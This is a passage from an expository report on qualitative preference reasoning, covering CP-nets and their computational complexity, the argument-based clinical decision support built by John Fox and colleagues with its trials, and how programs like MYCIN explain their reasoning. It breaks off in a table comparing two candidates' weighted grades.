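We find the best meal by following the arrows and assigning each variable its best value given the earlier choices. The main course is meat, so the soup is fish soup, and therefore the wine is white. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the same procedure gives fish as the main course, vegetable soup and red wine.

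Comparing two meals takes more work. The net implies that one meal is better than another if it ranks higher in every ranking that agrees with all the tables. An improving flip changes one variable to a value ranked higher in its table and leaves everything else unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues prove that an acyclic net, where no path of arrows leads back to its start, implies that one meal is better than another exactly when a chain of improving flips leads from the worse meal to the better one.

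For example, the net implies that meat with fish soup and red wine is better than fish with fish soup and white wine. The chain starts from the worse meal:

1. With fish as the main course, vegetable soup is better than fish soup. This gives fish, vegetable soup and white wine.
2. With vegetable soup, red wine is better than white. This gives fish, vegetable soup and red wine.
3. Meat is better than fish. This gives meat, vegetable soup and red wine.
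4. With meat, fish soup is better than vegetable soup. This gives meat, fish soup and red wine.

The two meals have the same soup, but the chain has to change the soup and then change it back, because the diner prefers red wine only with vegetable soup. The order of the steps also matters. If the first step changed fish to meat, it would give the best meal of all, which no flip can improve, so the chain could never reach the meal with red wine.

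The only two meals that remain incomparable are meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first has the better main course, but its soup is wrong for meat and its wine is wrong for that soup. In the second, only the main course is wrong. No chain of flips leads from either meal to the other, so rankings that fit the diner's statements can put either meal higher.

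The net orders the other 27 pairs, which is an unusually large share. A CP-net with ten independent two-valued variables orders only about 11% of pairs.

### Priorities that nobody stated

The dinner net also implies that meat with fish soup and red wine is better than meat with vegetable soup and red wine. The first meal has the wrong wine for its soup, and the second has the wrong soup for its main course. In this net, then, the wrong soup is worse than the wrong wine, although the diner never ranked soup above wine. Boutilier and colleagues call this property somewhat surprising. It follows from the "all else being equal" reading, under which his preference for fish soup with meat holds even when the wine has to be red.

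He might object that he likes fish soup because he expects white wine with it. On the normality reading, his statement would then not apply to a dinner where only red is available. A program that builds a net from such statements should therefore show him a few of these consequences before relying on the net.

Indifference causes a similar problem. Suppose a diner does not mind whether she has meat or fish, as long as she has red wine with meat and white with fish. If the main course is a parent of the wine, the tables imply that meat with red is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white, which is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. Meat with red would then be better than itself. This happens because the table mistranslates her preference. She is indifferent between meat and fish when the wine can change to match, but the table records indifference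 when the wine stays the same.

A net with arrows in both directions between food and wine can represent a diner who wants the two to match. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) use this case in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* to show that acyclic nets are too limited. Their diner prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine, and he also prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. These preferences are consistent, but no acyclic net over the same two variables can represent them. Treating food and wine as one variable with four values would also work, but it would require larger tables.

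### How hard the comparisons are

Finding the best combination is easy in an acyclic net, but deciding whether the net implies that one option is better than another can be very hard. The table gives the main results for n variables.

| Task | Type of net | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best combination | acyclic | time proportional to n |
| Sort m options without contradicting the net | acyclic | time proportional to at most nm² |
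| Compare two options | two-valued, each variable has at most one parent (a tree) | time proportional to at most n² |
| Compare two options | two-valued, no loops even if the arrows' directions are ignored (a polytree) | polynomial time |
| Compare two options | two-valued, at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Compare two options | two-valued, acyclic in general | NP-hard |
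| Compare two options | cycles allowed, even if the net is consistent | PSPACE-complete |
| Check that the net is consistent | cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer to a problem in NP. The NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and nobody knows a fast method that always solves them. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. The hardest problems in PSPACE, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

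The results for acyclic nets come from Boutilier and colleagues, who assume a fixed limit on the number of parents when they compare two options. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, report that comparison is NP-hard even if no variable has more than three parents and there is at most one path between any two variables. It was still unknown whether comparison in acyclic two-valued nets is always in NP.

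Goldsmith and colleagues proved the PSPACE results using a similarity between comparing options and planning. The worse option is the starting state, the better one is the goal, and each flip is an action possible only under certain conditions. Their proofs use nets written as compact logical rules, which can be exponentially shorter than full tables. They left open whether the results still hold when each variable has a limited number of parents.

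These are worst cases, and many comparisons are easier in practice. A program can often rule out large parts of the search, and *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) found in experiments that its method was more effective than earlier ones.

### Answering "why is A above B?"

When a program finds a chain of flips, the chain answers this question, and the user can check each step against something she has said. But even in a tree, some comparisons need chains whose length is proportional to n². Boutilier and colleagues cite a result by Carmel Domshlak that some acyclic nets require chains exponentially long in n when the number of parents is not limited. Lukasiewicz and Malizia cite a conjecture by Thomas Allen that chains of roughly n² steps are always enough in acyclic two-valued nets. The two claims conflict, so it is unclear how long the worst explanations are. A chain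 can also pass through options that don't exist, such as a meal the restaurant doesn't serve.

Sorting a list is much faster because the program doesn't have to look for chains. For two options A and B, it finds the variables on which they differ but agree on everything further up the arrows. If A has the better value on all of these variables, the net cannot imply that B is better, so the program may put A first. It would therefore list meat with vegetable soup and white wine above fish with vegetable soup and red wine, although the two are incomparable. If the diner asks why, the program can truthfully answer only that his statements permit this order but do not require it.

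A program may also fail to find a chain because it ran out of time. It should then report that it has not determined whether the user's statements settle the comparison. It can conclude that the options are incomparable only if it has proved that no chain exists in either direction.

Sweeping through the net is also less useful when only some combinations are available. Fixing the main course as fish causes no difficulty, but a budget or a rule about which parts fit together restricts several variables at once. Goldsmith and colleagues note that with such constraints, even checking that no available option beats a given one is PSPACE-complete if chains may pass through unavailable options.

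### Interests behind the conditions

Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Interest-Based Preference Reasoning*, propose to explain conditional preferences by interests that the user has not stated, and then to remove the conditions. In their example, someone prefers to take an umbrella when it rains and to leave it at home when it doesn't. They derive this from two interests, staying dry and not carrying things unnecessarily:

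| Situation | Stays dry | Carries nothing unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | yes | yes |
| Rain, no umbrella | no | yes |
| No rain, umbrella | yes | no |
| No rain, no umbrella | yes | yes |

In either weather, the better option satisfies both interests. The wish to stay dry does not determine the preference on a dry day, when it is satisfied with or without the umbrella. The word "unnecessarily" is implicitly conditional, because whether the umbrella is necessary depends on whether it rains.

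Without this condition, the wish to carry nothing would conflict with the wish to stay dry when it rains, so the user would also have to rank dryness above carrying nothing. Under the lexicographic rule, she would then take the umbrella in the rain because it keeps her dry. On a dry day, she would stay dry either way, so she would leave it at home to avoid carrying anything.

Rain now appears only in the factual rule that people without umbrellas get wet in it. Anyone can check this rule, and the wish to stay dry also applies to options the original statement did not mention. If the user has a good raincoat, a program can infer that she doesn't need the umbrella, whereas a program with only the conditional preference would still recommend taking it. Knowing people's interests can improve negotiations for the same reason. Visser and colleagues retell the story of two sisters who split an orange,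 although one needed only the peel and the other only the flesh.

Their main example is Mark, who is negotiating a job contract and wants wealth, status and time with his family. A high salary gives him both wealth and status, and a high position also gives him status, so he cares about the position only if the salary is low. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that a high salary and a high position together might give him more status than either would alone, but their model cannot represent this because it treats each interest as either met or unmet.

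The proposal does less well on an example that Visser and colleagues take from Boutilier and colleagues. A man choosing evening dress prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. If the jacket and trousers are the same colour, he prefers a red shirt, because a white one would make the outfit too colourless. If they differ, he prefers a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy. Visser and colleagues replace the preference about shirts with an interest in a good combination of colours. A program then needs a rule for which combinations are good. That rule still makes the choice of shirt depend on whether the jacket and trousers match, and unlike the rule about rain, it describes the man's taste.

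The same step is possible for any CP-net. One could replace the diner's table for soup with an interest in "a soup that suits the main course" and define "suits" by copying the table. Being able to reduce a conditional preference to an interest therefore proves little. Similarly, a priority base can reproduce any ranking of houses if its properties can be invented.

A stated interest is more informative if its definition is simpler than the table or applies to new cases. For instance, the man might want exactly two colours in his outfit, a rule that would also cover scarves and shoes. This rule gives the right answer for seven of the eight outfits, but fails for a black jacket and trousers with a white shirt, which he finds colourless despite the two colours. His interest must be something else, or he may simply like some combinations and not others.

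Replacing the table also changes the ranking. The CP-net implies that a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt are better than the same outfit with white trousers. If the three criteria (black jacket, black trousers and good combination) have no order of importance, these outfits are incomparable, since one has the better trousers and the other the better combination. Ranking jacket and trousers above the combination restores the CP-net's order. Visser and colleagues see no reason to require this, and their system also allows the combination to come first. The user can therefore choose a priority that a CP-net would impose, but she has to specify it herself.

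### Learning a net from choices

A program could also try to learn the tables from the user's choices. Much of the research uses swaps, which are pairs of options that differ in only one variable. The user's choice between the two options shows directly which value they prefer under one set of conditions. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, review the earlier results and add their own.

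Learning a CP-net without swaps is hard even if the user's preferences fit one perfectly. Yannis Dimopoulos and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard just to check whether a given acyclic net agrees with a set of comparisons, even if no variable has more than two parents and the options in each pair differ in at most two variables. They concluded that no efficient method can learn such nets from arbitrary random comparisons, even approximately. Efficient learning is possible from random swaps, however.

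Alanazi and colleagues let the program choose the swaps and ask the user which option she prefers. Their algorithms recover an acyclic net exactly, using close to the minimum number of questions for this method. For nets in which each variable has at most one parent, the algorithms also handle some wrong or missing answers, under certain assumptions about the errors.

The number of questions a program needs depends on how many parents each variable can have. Alanazi and colleagues calculate the VC dimension of each class of nets, which is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers fits some net in the class. For n two-valued variables, it is 2ⁿ − 1 if there is no limit on parents, and at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1 if each variable has at most k. In the worst case, a program needs at least about 0.415 times the VC dimension in questions, even if it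 can also show the user a complete net and ask for a counterexample. With ten variables, this lower bound is 425 questions for unrestricted acyclic nets, but only 8 if each variable has at most one parent.

Everyday choices are rarely swaps. Every pair of the four hotels in the opening example differs in at least three columns, so we can infer little about any single table from a booking. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) described learning from such choices as a challenging problem that earlier work had not addressed. Researchers have since used statistical tests and evolutionary algorithms to learn approximate nets from inconsistent data. The theorems about exact learning assume that the user's preferences have the form of a CP-net, and they cannot establish that this is true of real shoppers or patients.

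Even a perfectly learned net would not contain the user's interests. It could record that she takes an umbrella when it rains, but a program would still have to ask her why before advising her about a raincoat. Visser and colleagues left open how a program should elicit such interests.

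## Deriving a recommendation from arguments for and against

Priority bases and CP-nets need the user's preferences before they can compare any options. A doctor choosing a treatment usually starts with a patient, some general medical knowledge and several considerations that point in different directions. From the late 1970s, John Fox and colleagues developed programs for such decisions. Their method, symbolic decision theory, has four steps, which Fox, in *The CREDO stack*, sets out:

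1. Reason from beliefs about the patient to a goal.
2. Propose options that could achieve the goal, each with at least one valid argument in its favour.
3. Construct the arguments for and against each option.
4. Aggregate these arguments into an order of preference.

Fox and Krause represent an argument as a claim, its grounds (the facts and rules from which it is derived) and a label for its strength. In ordinary logic, a second proof of a claim adds nothing. But medical rules have exceptions, so the conclusion that a patient has cancer may be wrong even if it follows from the rules. The program therefore collects further arguments for and against the claim, and each one raises or lowers the support for it.

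### Whether to remove a polyp

Fox and Parsons, in *On using arguments for reasoning about actions and values*, work through a small treatment choice. A patient has polyps in the colon, which are benign but could become cancerous. Surgery would remove them, but it is unpleasant and has side effects. The program starts from these statements:

| Statement | Type | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has colonic polyps | belief | ++ |
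| Polyps may lead to cancer | belief | + |
| Cancer may lead to loss of life | belief | + |
| Loss of life is intolerable | value | ++ |
| Surgery stops the polyps from becoming cancerous | belief | ++ |
| Surgery has side effects | belief | ++ |
| Avoiding side effects is desirable | value | + |

For a belief, a double plus means there is reason to think it true, and a single plus means only that something supports it. For a value, a double plus means it is required, and a single plus means it is only desirable.

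The program derives its goal from the first four statements. The polyps could kill the patient, and loss of life is intolerable, so the program looks for a way to prevent the patient's death. Surgery is an option because it stops the polyps from becoming cancerous. The alternative is to leave the polyps alone, which avoids the side effects of surgery.

To build the argument for surgery, the program combines the beliefs about what surgery achieves with the value of the result. The argument gets a double plus only if all the beliefs and the value have one. Since polyps only may lead to cancer, the argument for surgery gets a single plus. The argument against surgery also gets a single plus, because the side effects are certain but avoiding them is only desirable.

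The two sides are now balanced, and Fox and Parsons break the tie by comparing the values. Loss of life is intolerable and side effects are merely undesirable, so side effects are preferable to loss of life, and the program ranks surgery higher. Before committing to surgery, the program must also establish that no further argument would rule it out.

This comparison ignores how likely the cancer is. The argument "Polyps may lead to cancer" gets a single plus whether the polyps would kill one patient in ten or one in ten thousand. The program recommends surgery in both cases, although the side effects may well be the greater harm in the second.

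The distinction between beliefs and values matters because "support" has two meanings. Symptoms support a diagnosis of cancer by giving reason to believe it, whereas the fact that cancer is intolerable supports chemotherapy by giving reason to act. Fox and Parsons accept that values are subjective and that justifying them may end with "because I say so" or an appeal to the law or the church. Their system takes these basic values as given, just as a priority base takes its properties as given.

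### Combining the arguments

A doctor can check the beliefs in the table against the medical literature and ask the patient about the values. The recommendation also depends on how the program combines the arguments, which again involves numbers or priorities.

The simplest method, which Fox and Krause describe, scores each option by the proportion of its arguments that support it. Surgery has one argument for and one against, so it scores 1/2. If the rules list pain, bleeding and infection separately instead of "side effects", surgery has one argument for and three against, and its score falls to 1/4, although nothing about the patient has changed. The method therefore needs a convention for what counts as one argument. Fox and Krause admit that equal weights seem unsatisfactory, but they cite evidence that decision procedures without weights can work well.

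Another method gives each argument a weight. In *Towards a general model for argumentation services*, Fox, Black and colleagues allow weights between 0 and 1, which a program can combine by standard probabilistic or decision-theoretic methods. If the program adds them, the result is an additive score with arguments in place of criteria. The table shows how the choice of method affects the polyp case, using made-up weights.

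| Method | Side effects as one argument | Pain, bleeding and infection as three |
|---|---|---|
| Count the arguments | tie | leave the polyps |
| Weights: cancer 0.9, each side effect 0.2 | surgery (0.9 to 0.2) | surgery (0.9 to 0.6) |
| Weights: cancer 0.9, each side effect 0.4 | surgery (0.9 to 0.4) | leave the polyps (0.9 to 1.2) |
| Treat any conflict as indeterminate | no recommendation | no recommendation |
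| Put saving life before avoiding side effects | surgery | surgery |

The arguments stay readable under every method. But with weights, the choice can depend on whether a side effect is weighted 0.2 or 0.4, which a patient may find as hard to judge as any other score. The method in the last row uses the lexicographic rule, which requires a ranking of the values instead of numbers.

Some sets of labels have a built-in priority. Fox and colleagues describe one with the labels confirming, supporting, opposing and excluding. A confirming or excluding argument dominates any number of weaker ones, so a severe allergy to the anaesthetic could rule out surgery whatever its benefits. Two such arguments can conflict. Fox and Parsons give the example of euthanasia, where an absolute ban on killing may conflict with the view that a loved one's pain is intolerable. They leave the result undefined because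 they do not want their system to introduce a simple rule for such cases.

Counting and weighting both treat arguments as separate items, but one argument may undermine another. Fox and Parsons describe an argument for raising income tax to pay for more public spending. A second argument is that higher taxes would reduce the incentive to work, so revenue might not rise. This second argument counts against the tax increase and also casts doubt on whether the benefit promised by the first would occur.

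In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of how arguments defeat each other. It uses only a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Suppose that, according to a biopsy report, the polyps are of a kind that does not become cancerous. The report attacks the argument for surgery. If nothing attacks the report, the program accepts it and rejects the argument for surgery. Only the side effects remain, so the recommendation is to leave the polyps alone, however much weight the cancer had. If the laboratory later finds that it mixed up two samples, that finding defeats the report, and the argument for surgery counts again because its only attacker has been defeated.

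This dispute needs no weights or priorities because it is about a fact. But when two arguments attack each other, as "operate to prevent cancer" and "do not operate, to avoid side effects" do, Dung's theory allows two acceptable sets of arguments, one for each recommendation. The usual way to choose between them is to add a preference order, under which an attack fails if the target ranks above the attacker. Fox and colleagues' program first removes the defeated arguments, then combines the strengths of the remaining ones into a single value for each option.

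A clear lead for one option may not justify a decision. Fox and Krause point out that a chance run of findings can favour one option until more data reverse the ranking. They suggest acting on the leading diagnosis only if no further information would change the ranking, or only if it explains all the symptoms. Sometimes the program can also construct an argument that the choice does not matter. For instance, gastric and duodenal ulcers have similar symptoms, but the same type of drug treats both. Fox and Parsons acknowledge that checking for every argument that might change the result could take a great deal of computation.

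### Arguing about the priorities

If the recommendation depends on a priority, the user may want a reason for the priority too. Lawyers face this problem when two legal norms conflict. They can prefer the norm from the higher authority, the more recent one or the more specific one, but these principles may favour different sides. A lawyer who relies on one of them has to show why it applies in this case and the others do not.

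*Argumentation with justified preferences* extends ASPIC+ to justify the preferences between arguments. ASPIC+ is a formal system that constructs arguments from strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which allow exceptions. The standard version takes the preference order as an input. The extended version attaches a condition, called a guard, to each criterion for ordering arguments, and can use a criterion only after deriving its guard. It works in rounds, so preferences justified in one round can affect the conclusions of the next.

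One example concerns a robot that moves boxes to a store. It can carry box 4, the smallest, together with box 1 or box 2, but it has to carry box 3 alone. It has two criteria:

- If the robot is near the store, selecting box 4 has priority over selecting box 3.
- If the robot selects box 4, selecting box 1 has priority over selecting box 2.

In the first round, neither criterion is active, so the robot could take boxes 1 and 4, boxes 2 and 4, or box 3. All three sets of conclusions include the fact that the robot is near the store, which activates the first criterion. In the second round, that criterion rules out box 3. Both remaining loads include box 4, which activates the second criterion, so only the load of boxes 1 and 4 remains in the third round.

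A clinic could write a similar rule that puts avoiding side effects before preventing a distant cancer if the patient is frail. The program could then justify the priority by deriving from the patient's records that she is frail, and her family could dispute this like any other fact. But the program takes the link between frailty and the priority as given, and a criterion with an empty guard applies without any justification. The method therefore only postpones the regress that Piper described, although the regress may end at a rule that more people accept.

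The consistency of these priorities depends on the assumption that if two criteria conflict, their guards conflict too, so the two criteria can never apply in the same case. The paper concedes that this may be too strong, since people in moral or aesthetic dilemmas can have good grounds for incompatible criteria. For example, a frail patient who is desperate to live as long as possible might meet the guards of two opposite priorities.

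A priority can also make the arguments that justified it unacceptable. In one example, a criterion becomes active because two arguments are acceptable in the first round. Once active, it blocks an attack, so neither argument is acceptable any more. The criterion then becomes inactive, the two arguments become acceptable again, and the process repeats without end. The paper advises stopping after the second round when this happens. It also shows that the loop cannot occur under a stricter definition of an acceptable set, which requires the set to attack every argument outside it.

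### PROforma

Fox and colleagues created PROforma, a language for describing clinical processes in a form that a computer can run. It has four types of task. A decision contains the options, the patterns for constructing arguments and the rules for recommending an option. An enquiry requests information, such as a test result. An action sends something to the outside world, such as an alert to a nurse. A plan groups tasks together and specifies whether they run in sequence or at the same time.

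In a typical PROforma program, the doctor sees a list of options with the recommended ones marked. She can open an option to read the arguments for and against it, then open an argument to see the published evidence behind it. She does not have to read all of this for every patient, but she can consult it if she disagrees with a recommendation.

Developers have used PROforma to build systems that help clinicians prescribe drugs, treat children with leukaemia and interpret mammograms. Fox also lists a symptom checker run by Britain's National Health Service and a national programme for family doctors in New Zealand, which covers conditions such as childhood asthma. The most ambitious project, CREDO, aimed to support the whole course of breast cancer care, which Fox and colleagues divide into about 220 services and 65 significant decisions.

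### The clinical studies

Fox, who co-authored the main trials, writes that all trials up to that time had shown measurable benefits. Most of the main trials tested whether doctors did better with a program than without it, which cannot show whether a logical model is better than a numerical one.

In the earliest study, *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997) invited a random sample of 50 family doctors from an area of Oxfordshire, and 42 agreed to take part. The doctors prescribed for 36 simulated cases based on real consultations. The study compared three levels of computer support, including a control, so it did not compare arguments with numerical scores.

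Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, studied the first assessment of patients with suspected breast cancer, in which a clinician has to assess the genetic risk, choose scans and a biopsy method, and decide what to do next. Twenty-four clinicians each took five simulated patients through these decisions with the program's advice and another five without it, for a total of 120 cases in each condition.

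| Journeys with at least one | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the guidelines | 60 | 16 |
| Potentially critical departure | 16 | 1 |
| Critical departure that the clinic would probably not have caught | 10 | 1 |

The differences are large, but an expert panel determined the right answers, and the program's 125 arguments and facts reproduced the panel's recommendations in all 15 test cases. The study therefore measured how much clinicians improve when given advice already known to be right. It does not show how often the program would be right about a new patient. It also does not separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the reasons for them, because the version without advice left out both. Clinicians might have done equally well with just a tick beside the recommended option.

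Specialists from several fields often decide on cancer treatment in a team meeting. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues developed a program called MATE for these meetings (*Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*, 2012). *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes its trial at the Royal Free hospital in London. According to Fox, the program's recommendations followed best practice significantly more often than the team's own decisions did. This is to be expected of a program built from guidelines, and a team may have good reasons to depart from them.

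Other computer tools have had mixed results in breast cancer meetings. The systematic review *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* covers seven studies that used such tools to check or support adherence to guidelines. Two reported that adherence improved after the tools were introduced, while five still found departures in some situations. Adherence was lower for older patients. Some of these departures may have been sensible allowances for frailty and others undertreatment, but measuring adherence cannot distinguish between them.

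Only one of the trials compared a PROforma program with a numerical one. In *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer*, Emery, Walton and colleagues (2000) asked 36 family doctors in Buckinghamshire to manage 18 simulated women with a family history of cancer. For each woman, the doctor had to draw a family tree and decide whether to reassure her or refer her to a breast unit or a genetics clinic. Each doctor handled six cases with the PROforma program, RAGs, six with Cyrillic, which calculates numerical risks, and six with pen and paper.

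| Median result | RAGs | Cyrillic | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions out of 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate family trees out of 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Seconds per case | 178 | 203 | 124 |

Thirty-three of the 36 doctors (92%) preferred RAGs overall. Fox and colleagues later cited the study as showing that 93% preferred "the argument based presentation" to a conventional statistical system. But the doctors were comparing whole programs, which also differed in other ways. RAGs had a simpler interface, and its designers had adapted it for family doctors after an earlier study with 15 of them, reported in *Computer support for recording and interpreting family histories* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 1999). Cyrillic was designed for clinical geneticists and required users to understand family relationships that were unfamiliar to some doctors in the trial.

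According to Emery and colleagues, the most important difference was that RAGs recommended what to do with each patient, while Cyrillic gave only a risk. Unless the risk was very high or very low, the number alone was not enough to help the doctors decide. They rarely ignored the advice from RAGs, and most of their mistakes with RAGs came from entering the wrong data.

RAGs also relied on numbers, since its referral guidelines come from the Claus model, a mathematical model of breast cancer risk based on a study of 4,730 cases. Cyrillic uses the same model. The trial is good evidence that family doctors find a recommendation more useful than a percentage. To test whether the arguments themselves help, researchers could add the same referral advice to Cyrillic's risk figures, give both programs the same interface and repeat the comparison.

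## When a derivation counts as an explanation

The trial with family doctors could not show whether reading a program's arguments helps anyone. This is hard to show partly because people who ask a program "why?" may want different things. Alice, for example, ranks cost above quality and quality above neighbourhood. Her program puts house d1 above house d2 and could explain this in four ways.

| Kind of explanation | Answer to "why is d1 above d2?" |
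|---|---|
| Disclose the model | Your priorities are cost, quality and neighbourhood, in that order, and the first one that separates two houses decides. |
| Trace the steps | Both houses are cheap, so cost ties. Both are of poor quality, so quality ties. Only d1 is in a good neighbourhood, so d1 ranks higher. |
| Name what decided the case | d1 is in a better neighbourhood. |
| Justify the rules | A good neighbourhood matters to you because you walk home late at night. |

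Alice can work out the trace and the deciding property from the list of priorities when there are only three yes-or-no properties, but she could not do so with several hundred rules.

Unlike the other answers, which are about the program, the justification is about Alice's life. A logical model contains the information needed to list its priorities, trace its steps and identify the deciding property. It can rank houses without containing any information about why a neighbourhood matters, so it may provide a complete derivation for every recommendation but no justification for any of its rules.

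### Why rule traces disappointed their builders

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, became the model for explanation by tracing steps. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that this feature grew out of a debugging command, added by MYCIN's developer Edward Shortliffe, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. His group then realised that an English version could partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

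A doctor could type WHY when MYCIN asked a question, and HOW when it reached a conclusion. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asks whether he is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY and learns that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. She types WHY again and learns that this bears on whether he has received steroids. When she types WHY a third time, MYCIN shows a rule that treats steroid use as evidence for *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria.

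Every answer accurately describes what the program was doing, but the doctor still has not learned why steroids point to those bacteria. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, but MYCIN had no record of this.

Clancey found out how much MYCIN's rules left out when he built GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule mentions neither bones nor teeth. MYCIN did not need these intermediate steps because they are the same for every child. Clancey reports that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, so asking them would not always have supplied the missing reasons.

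The traces also didn't show why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order. MYCIN tried its rules in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 came before rule 543. A student could easily mistake this order for a diagnostic strategy. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) treats strategic explanation as a separate category and gives the example of a car-repair program that checks the fuel system first because the symptoms suggest a fuel problem. A program needs an explicit strategy to give such an explanation, and MYCIN's was implicit in how its developers had arranged the rules.

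A program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis had the same problem. In 1979, medical students and fellows tried it and asked questions aloud, which its developer answered himself. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) quotes one user who asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not give this reason. Its trace for a patient with an underactive thyroid shows that it set a reduction factor to 0.67 and updated several internal lists, but includes no medical reason for the reduction. Swartout compares the program to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

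Another user did not know how to answer the question "Is the renal function stable?" because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally, but no worse than before. A trace would not have helped, since a derivation from "renal function is stable" is useless if the doctor and the programmer mean different things by "stable".

The simplest remedy is to write a justification by hand for each part of the program, but a programmer can then change the code without changing the text, and the program will give a reason for something it no longer does. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, avoids this by writing the program itself. It starts from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and records which of them it used for each piece of code. When a doctor asks why the program reduces the digitalis dose when blood calcium is high, XPLAIN can trace that step to the fact that extra calcium, like digitalis,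 makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm.

Such a record accurately shows where a rule came from, but the rule may still be wrong. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see the justifications he had wanted in the 1970s as design rationales written afterwards. They help later readers interpret and improve a rule, but they do not prove it correct.

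It is also unclear where a justification should stop. The one for tetracycline soon leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, and nobody asks why black teeth are undesirable. But a familiar explanation can be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

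Southwick summarises these experiences as "shallow rules give shallow explanations". The problem is smaller for preferences than for medical facts, because Alice is the authority on whether neighbourhoods matter to her. But every logical model also needs factual rules, and the problem remains for those. Rule-based models can also contain obscure numbers. MYCIN attached a "certainty factor" such as 0.4 to many conclusions, and according to Clancey these numbers generally mixed how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. A doctor who disagreed with the 0.4 therefore could not tell whether she was disputing a belief or a value judgement.

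### The criterion that decided the case

A trace can also be too long to be useful. In *Explaining Qualitative Preference Models*, Visser, Hindriks and Jonker argue that even experts may struggle to find the reason for a preference in a large model, and that most users would find the model too technical. They propose having the program name only the criteria that decided the comparison. Their method applies to the trees of counting and lexicographic criteria described earlier, and gives different kinds of explanation for strict preference, indifference and incomparability.

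Their main example is abstract, so this version gives its four criteria everyday names. A buyer ranks cost above quality in importance, and quality above the garden. She also ranks the commute above the garden, but has not decided how the commute compares with cost or quality.

| House | Cost | Quality | Commute | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | within budget | very good | 20 min by car | none |
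| 2 | within budget | good | 90 min by bus | large |
| 3 | within budget | good | 90 min by bus | large |
| 4 | over budget | poor | 40 min by train | small |

She would rather go by car or train than spend 90 minutes on a bus, but she cannot say whether the drive is better than the train.

House 1 is strictly better than house 2. A criterion explains this if it favours house 1, the houses tie on every criterion ranked above it, and no criterion whose priority relative to it is unsettled favours house 2. Quality meets these conditions because the houses tie on cost, which ranks above it. The commute also meets them, because nothing ranks above it. The program can give either reason. It leaves out the garden, which favours house 2 but ranks below both.

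Houses 2 and 3 are equally good because they tie on every criterion. No single criterion decides this, so the explanation has to list every tie.

Incomparability can arise in two ways. Houses 1 and 4 are incomparable because the buyer cannot compare their commutes, and no more important criterion decides between them. Houses 3 and 4 are incomparable because house 3 costs less, house 4 has the better commute, and she has not ranked either criterion above the other. In each case the explanation also shows what the program should ask her next. If she decides that cost matters more than the commute, house 3 moves above house 4. An additive score would have put one of these two houses first without showing that she had not decided which criterion matters more.

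Naming the deciding criterion works well as an explanation under the lexicographic rule because less important criteria cannot reverse the result. Alice's program ranks d1 above d3 on cost, and no improvement in d3's quality or neighbourhood would change that, so the answer "d1 is cheaper" omits nothing relevant. In a compensatory model, any criterion might have changed the result. Visser and colleagues had the intuition that people would find deciding criteria a natural explanation, and planned to test this on users later.

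The method is less convincing for counting criteria. In one example, the first option meets goals 1, 2 and 3, and the second meets goals 3 and 4. The program explains why the first option is preferred by citing goals 1 and 2, which only that option meets, but does not mention goal 4, which only the second option meets. A user who cares about goal 4 will wonder whether the program counted it. The explanation should include goal 4 and state that the first option won by two goals to one. Visser and colleagues list both sides when the count is tied. It would be better to list them every time, since goals in a counting criterion can make up for one another.

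### Turning a score into a derivation

In an additive score, often no single criterion decides. The two medical candidates from the beginning of the report are an example.

| Subject | Weight | x's grade minus y's | Effect on x's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 7 | +18 | +126 |
| Chemistry | 7 | −10 | −70 |
| Diagnosis | 6 | −10 | −60 |
| Epidemiology | 6 | −9 | −54 |
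| Forensic pathology | 5 | +8 | +40 |
| Genetics | 6 | +6 | +36 |

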